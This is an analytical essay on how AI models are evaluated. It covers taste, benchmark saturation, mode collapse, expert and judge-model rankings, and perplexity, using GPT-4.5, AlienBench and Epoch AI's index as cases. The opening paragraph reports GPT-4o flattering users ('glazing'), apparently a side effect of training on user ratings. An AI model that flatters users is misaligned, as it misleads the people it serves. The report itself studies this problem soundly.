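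In a post quoted on 29 April by Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, McLaughlin announced a first fix for GPT-4o's "glazing", slang for flattery. McLaughlin blamed a system message with "unintended behavior effects". This diagnosis was incomplete at best, since OpenAI blames the training in its full account. Willison later added that OpenAI had described the new system prompt as a temporary workaround while it withdrew the model. McLaughlin did not discuss in the post whether OpenAI had trusted its users' ratings too much.

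On his personal website, McLaughlin lists an interest in scaling up post-training and human feedback until they use as much computing power as pre-training. That interest is compatible with doubting a leaderboard that relies on anonymous visitors comparing two replies, because feedback can also come from experts or from people who have used a model for weeks.

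## Do other evaluators accept the case for open-ended tests and taste?

McLaughlin's longer texts contain little about taste, meaning judgment of quality where no answer key exists. In the 2024 essay on reasoners, McLaughlin credits the best programmers with it. McLaughlin came closest to discussing taste in models in an interview on 1 April 2025 with TBPN, an online talk show about technology. According to the summary in TBPN's *OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin on model naming chaos* (2025), McLaughlin claimed to have coined the phrase "big model smell" around the time of Claude 3 Opus, for a presence that some models have and benchmarks don't show. Users notice it when they push a model to extremes, with very long conversations, unfamiliar problems or tasks it must carry out on its own. McLaughlin also praised the humor of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at its release in February 2025, but only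 in short pieces, as its longer jokes still failed at the punchline.

McLaughlin never sets out the argument formally, but it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Users value qualities, such as humor and good judgment, that no answer key can capture.
2. Standard tests leave these qualities out.
3. Evaluators therefore need open-ended tasks and the judgment of informed people.

The demand for informed people goes further than AidanBench, which has no human graders. Most of the evidence on these points comes from people who were not replying to McLaughlin. The exceptions are Gwern, who mentions AidanBench by name, and Mathur and colleagues, who adapted its method for science questions.

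### GPT-4.5 and the "high taste" testers

GPT-4.5 is a good test of the first premise, because OpenAI's Sam Altman said at its release that it "won't crush benchmarks" but had "a magic to it". The blogger Zvi collected the reactions in *On GPT-4.5*. The economist Tyler Cowen saw the model as an attempt to improve aesthetics alone, and valued it for that. Altman said people were emailing OpenAI asking it never to withdraw the model. In OpenAI's own comparisons, testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 63% of professional requests, equivalent to a lead of about 92 points on LMArena's scale.

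Some of what people valued in GPT-4.5 may have been factual knowledge, which a standard test with an answer key can measure. A model that knows more will often seem wiser in conversation, and GPT-4.5 scored 62.5% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, posted answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to five humorous prompts and asked people on X which they preferred. TBPN's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025) reports that voters preferred the older model on four of the five, once by two to one. Karpathy preferred GPT-4.5 every time and attributed the gap to "high taste". But he had made the comparison himself and presumably knew which model wrote each answer. Zvi sided with the voters on four of the five prompts. When he asked Claude which answers were better, its guesses were more or less random.

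Five prompts are too few to show which model writes better. The poll does show how hard it is to use taste as evidence, because a preference for GPT-4.5 can be taken as confirming its quality, while a preference against it can be blamed on the voters' lack of taste. Zvi saw the danger of defining taste as whatever people with taste prefer, though he still thought the word referred to something real. Testers with taste could address this problem by predicting something others can check later, such as which model people will still choose after six months.

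McLaughlin's description of big model smell is easier to check than "taste" because it ties the quality to long tasks that a model must carry out on its own, and tests of such tasks should detect it. METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks that models can complete, placed GPT-4.5 below the reasoning model o1. That result counts against the idea that the quality appears in long tasks, or at least in the software tasks that METR mostly uses.

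### Benchmarks that ignore repetition

A test can miss a quality because of how it grades answers as well as what it asks. Gwern argues that existing benchmarks neither measure nor penalize mode collapse, because they grade each answer in isolation. A model that writes the same good poem for every user gets full marks every time.

Gwern thinks training on popularity makes this worse. Developers train models to predict what most people like, and they treat disagreement as noise. Suppose 60% of users prefer rhyming poems and 40% prefer free verse. A model trained to win votes will always rhyme, so the 40% will never get free verse. Researchers who developed one popular training method found that people disagreed about simple summaries up to 35% of the time. They saw this as a reason to use language models as substitute raters, but it might have been a reason to doubt that a single "human preference"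 exists.

Gwern thinks the problem is easy to fix once companies care about it. The music company Suno, for instance, replaced the model that wrote its monotonously rhyming lyrics, and the results improved. A benchmark that penalized repetition would give other companies a reason to care. Gwern's argument rests on impressions of a few products, however, and the claim that hardly any benchmark tests diversity is less true now that NoveltyBench exists.

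*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026), a newer test, provides some numbers on the second premise. Ten models described creatures from other planets. Three judge models then checked ten features of each creature, such as its symmetry and how it moves, and counted those that differed in kind from Earth's animals. Rolling counts as a difference in kind, but having six legs doesn't. The test doesn't use embeddings, so a model can't raise its score by rewording a familiar idea.

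GPT-6 Astra, which had saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath, came ninth of the ten models with 4.36 departures out of 10. Ministral 3 14B, a small open model, came first with 6.55. These scores seem to fit the gap McLaughlin describes, but longer descriptions mention more features, and adjusting for length reverses the order of the two models. Astra had 0.43 departures per 100 tokens (fragments of words), compared with 0.36 for Ministral.

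The instructions matter even more:

| Request | GPT-6 Astra | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine a creature on an alien planet | 3.07 | 6.88 |
| Make it as different from Earth's creatures as possible | 9.61 | 8.74 |

Astra can depart further from the familiar than Ministral, but it does so only when told to. AidanBench also measures variety when a model is asked for it, so it is closer to the second row than to the first, which shows what an ordinary request gets. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen do not cite AidanBench, and they warn against treating their scores as a measure of general creativity.

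### One general ability or many?

The second premise would matter much less if all abilities rose together, because evaluators could then estimate how good a model was at poetry from its score on a mathematics test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers some support for this. It describes an index that combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model, and that score predicts results on the individual benchmarks well. The post also applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum accounts for about half the variation, and every benchmark shown has a positive weight in it. Models that do well on GPQA therefore tend to do well on programming and games too.

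AidanBench doesn't seem to fit this pattern. Its correlation with LMArena ratings was only 0.188. If each test shared half its variation with one general ability and had nothing else in common with the other tests, its correlation with that ability would be the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71, and the correlation between any two tests would be 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks. With about 20 models, the margin of error around 0.188 would include 0.5. Correlations also shrink when the models in a sample are similar to one another. If *r* is the correlation in a varied group, and a second group varies only *k* times as much in the ability concerned, the second group's correlation will be about

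$$r' = \frac{kr}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2r^2}}$$

For *r* = 0.5 and *k* = 1/3, this gives 0.19, almost exactly AidanBench's figure. McLaughlin tested models available in mid-2024, while Epoch AI's data includes models from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5. Nobody has published the value of *k*, so the calculation shows only that the two findings could both be true.

Both could also be true because they concern different tests. The 12 benchmarks with most of the weight in the first component include GPQA, FrontierMath and several programming tests, and none of them resembles AidanBench. A general ability that affects scores on tests with checkable answers may not affect scores on tests without them. The first component also leaves half of the variation unexplained, even among those 39. Many models had not taken every test, so Epoch AI filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the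 tests look more alike than they are.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general ability. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them. Epoch AI leans slightly toward the contingent view because the second component separated Claude models from the rest. Claude models were good at acting on their own and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. The evidence is thin, since this component was only borderline significant.

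In his essay on reasoners, McLaughlin assumes something like the contingent world, because he holds that training on mathematics will not improve career advice. If he is right, standard scores are informative about taste only while companies also train for it. Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that models have not seen in training. It does not mention AidanBench, which would be a reasonable candidate if someone wrote new questions for it and ran it on the models in the index.

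### Who should judge the answers?

Karpathy responded to GPT-4.5 by saying there is "an evaluation crisis". He thought MMLU had long stopped being useful, a favorite programming test was too narrow, and companies had tuned their models to LMArena. He had turned to "vibe checks", or informal personal tests, but feared they were misleading because the samples were small and people find what they expect.

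AI companies nevertheless seek out such judgments. In *Becoming a High Taste Tester*, swyx explains that companies use the term "high taste testers" for influencers who can test new models in more interesting ways than a standard exam. swyx thinks people can learn to do this, partly by collecting good test questions from their own ChatGPT history. Companies can't easily train on a private collection, but it reflects one person's work, and an influencer who values early access has a reason to review models favorably.

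Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) tried expert judgment on a larger scale in *Creativity Benchmark*. In their study, 678 advertising and marketing professionals made 11,012 comparisons between pairs of anonymous answers from 16 models. Each answer was a short insight or campaign idea for one of 100 brands. The best model, DeepSeek Chat, would beat the worst, GPT-3.5 Turbo, only 61% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already old by then, so either models had improved little at this task or the professionals could not agree on which answers were better.

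Disagreement among voters would be enough to produce the result. If half the voters always choose one model and half always choose another, the two get equal ratings even though every voter sees a clear difference. There are hints of this in the data. Americans favored OpenAI's o3, while Australians and Britons tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat. Pooling votes into a ranking, even votes from experts, can therefore hide the differences in taste that the ranking was supposed to capture.

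Bhat and colleagues also had three judge models assess the same pairs, each with three sets of instructions. For each of the three kinds of request, they compared the judges' rankings of the models with the professionals' rankings. The 27 rank correlations ran from 0.04 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33. With 16 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only five of them did.

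They conclude that judge models cannot replace experts, but some of the mismatch probably comes from chance in the experts' rankings. Each model took part in roughly 460 comparisons per kind of request. With that few comparisons, the luckiest of 16 equally good models would appear to beat the unluckiest about 57% of the time, and most of the measured gaps on a single kind of request were no bigger than that. Even a perfect judge could not closely reproduce rankings so affected by chance. Better evidence that the judges are biased is that they often placed o3 near the top, while the experts put it in the middle.

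AidanBench's judge only has to reject answers that make no sense, so the finding is more of a problem for proposals to add a quality grade. Gwern wants such grading to be fully automatic, because human raters are slow and expensive and increasingly cheat by using AI. Judge models may do better with narrow questions. AlienBench's three judges agreed closely on how many features differed from Earth's (0.913 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), although models can agree with one another and still disagree with people.

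In another part of the marketing study, Bhat and colleagues gave the models standard creativity tasks, such as listing uses for a bicycle inner tube, which are much like AidanBench's questions about a brick and a blanket. A judge model's originality scores on these tasks had a correlation of only 0.33 with the professionals' ranking, too weak to rule out chance. Nearly every model got the top mark of 5 for its number of distinct ideas, so that score was saturated. AidanBench avoids this by setting no limit on the count, but a high count may still be a poor guide to which model would write a good campaign.

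They also measured variety by asking for ten separate answers to each request and averaging the embedding distances between them. Reasoning models' answers were neither more nor less varied than other models' answers. This differs from Mathur and colleagues' results, probably because the models here had no list of earlier answers to check.

### Harder tests and perplexity

Some evaluators would rather spend more on conventional benchmarks. In Epoch AI's discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a speaker defends GPQA as a test that took many experts to build and was worth the effort. It appeared at the end of 2023, before reasoning models, and by the speaker's account did not saturate until about two years later. That is a good answer to the complaint that scores soon bunch at the top. A combined index also helps, because harder tests can still separate models after easier ones no longer do.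 Neither remedy measures qualities that all the tests leave out, though the same money could pay experts to judge open-ended work.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure in November 2026 that needs no questions at all. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

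$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity is better. Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards, and was not proposing a test of taste.

Zvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but has two objections. Companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The measure also covers only pre-training. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Zvi infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning.

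The exception was GPT-4.5, which scored about as well on perplexity as the much later GPT-5.5. Its admirers complained that benchmarks understated its quality, so this result is what one would expect if big model smell comes from large-scale pre-training. However, the evidence comes from only one model, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to measure with. Perplexity also can't reveal flattery or mode collapse acquired in post-training, because OpenAI measures it before that stage.
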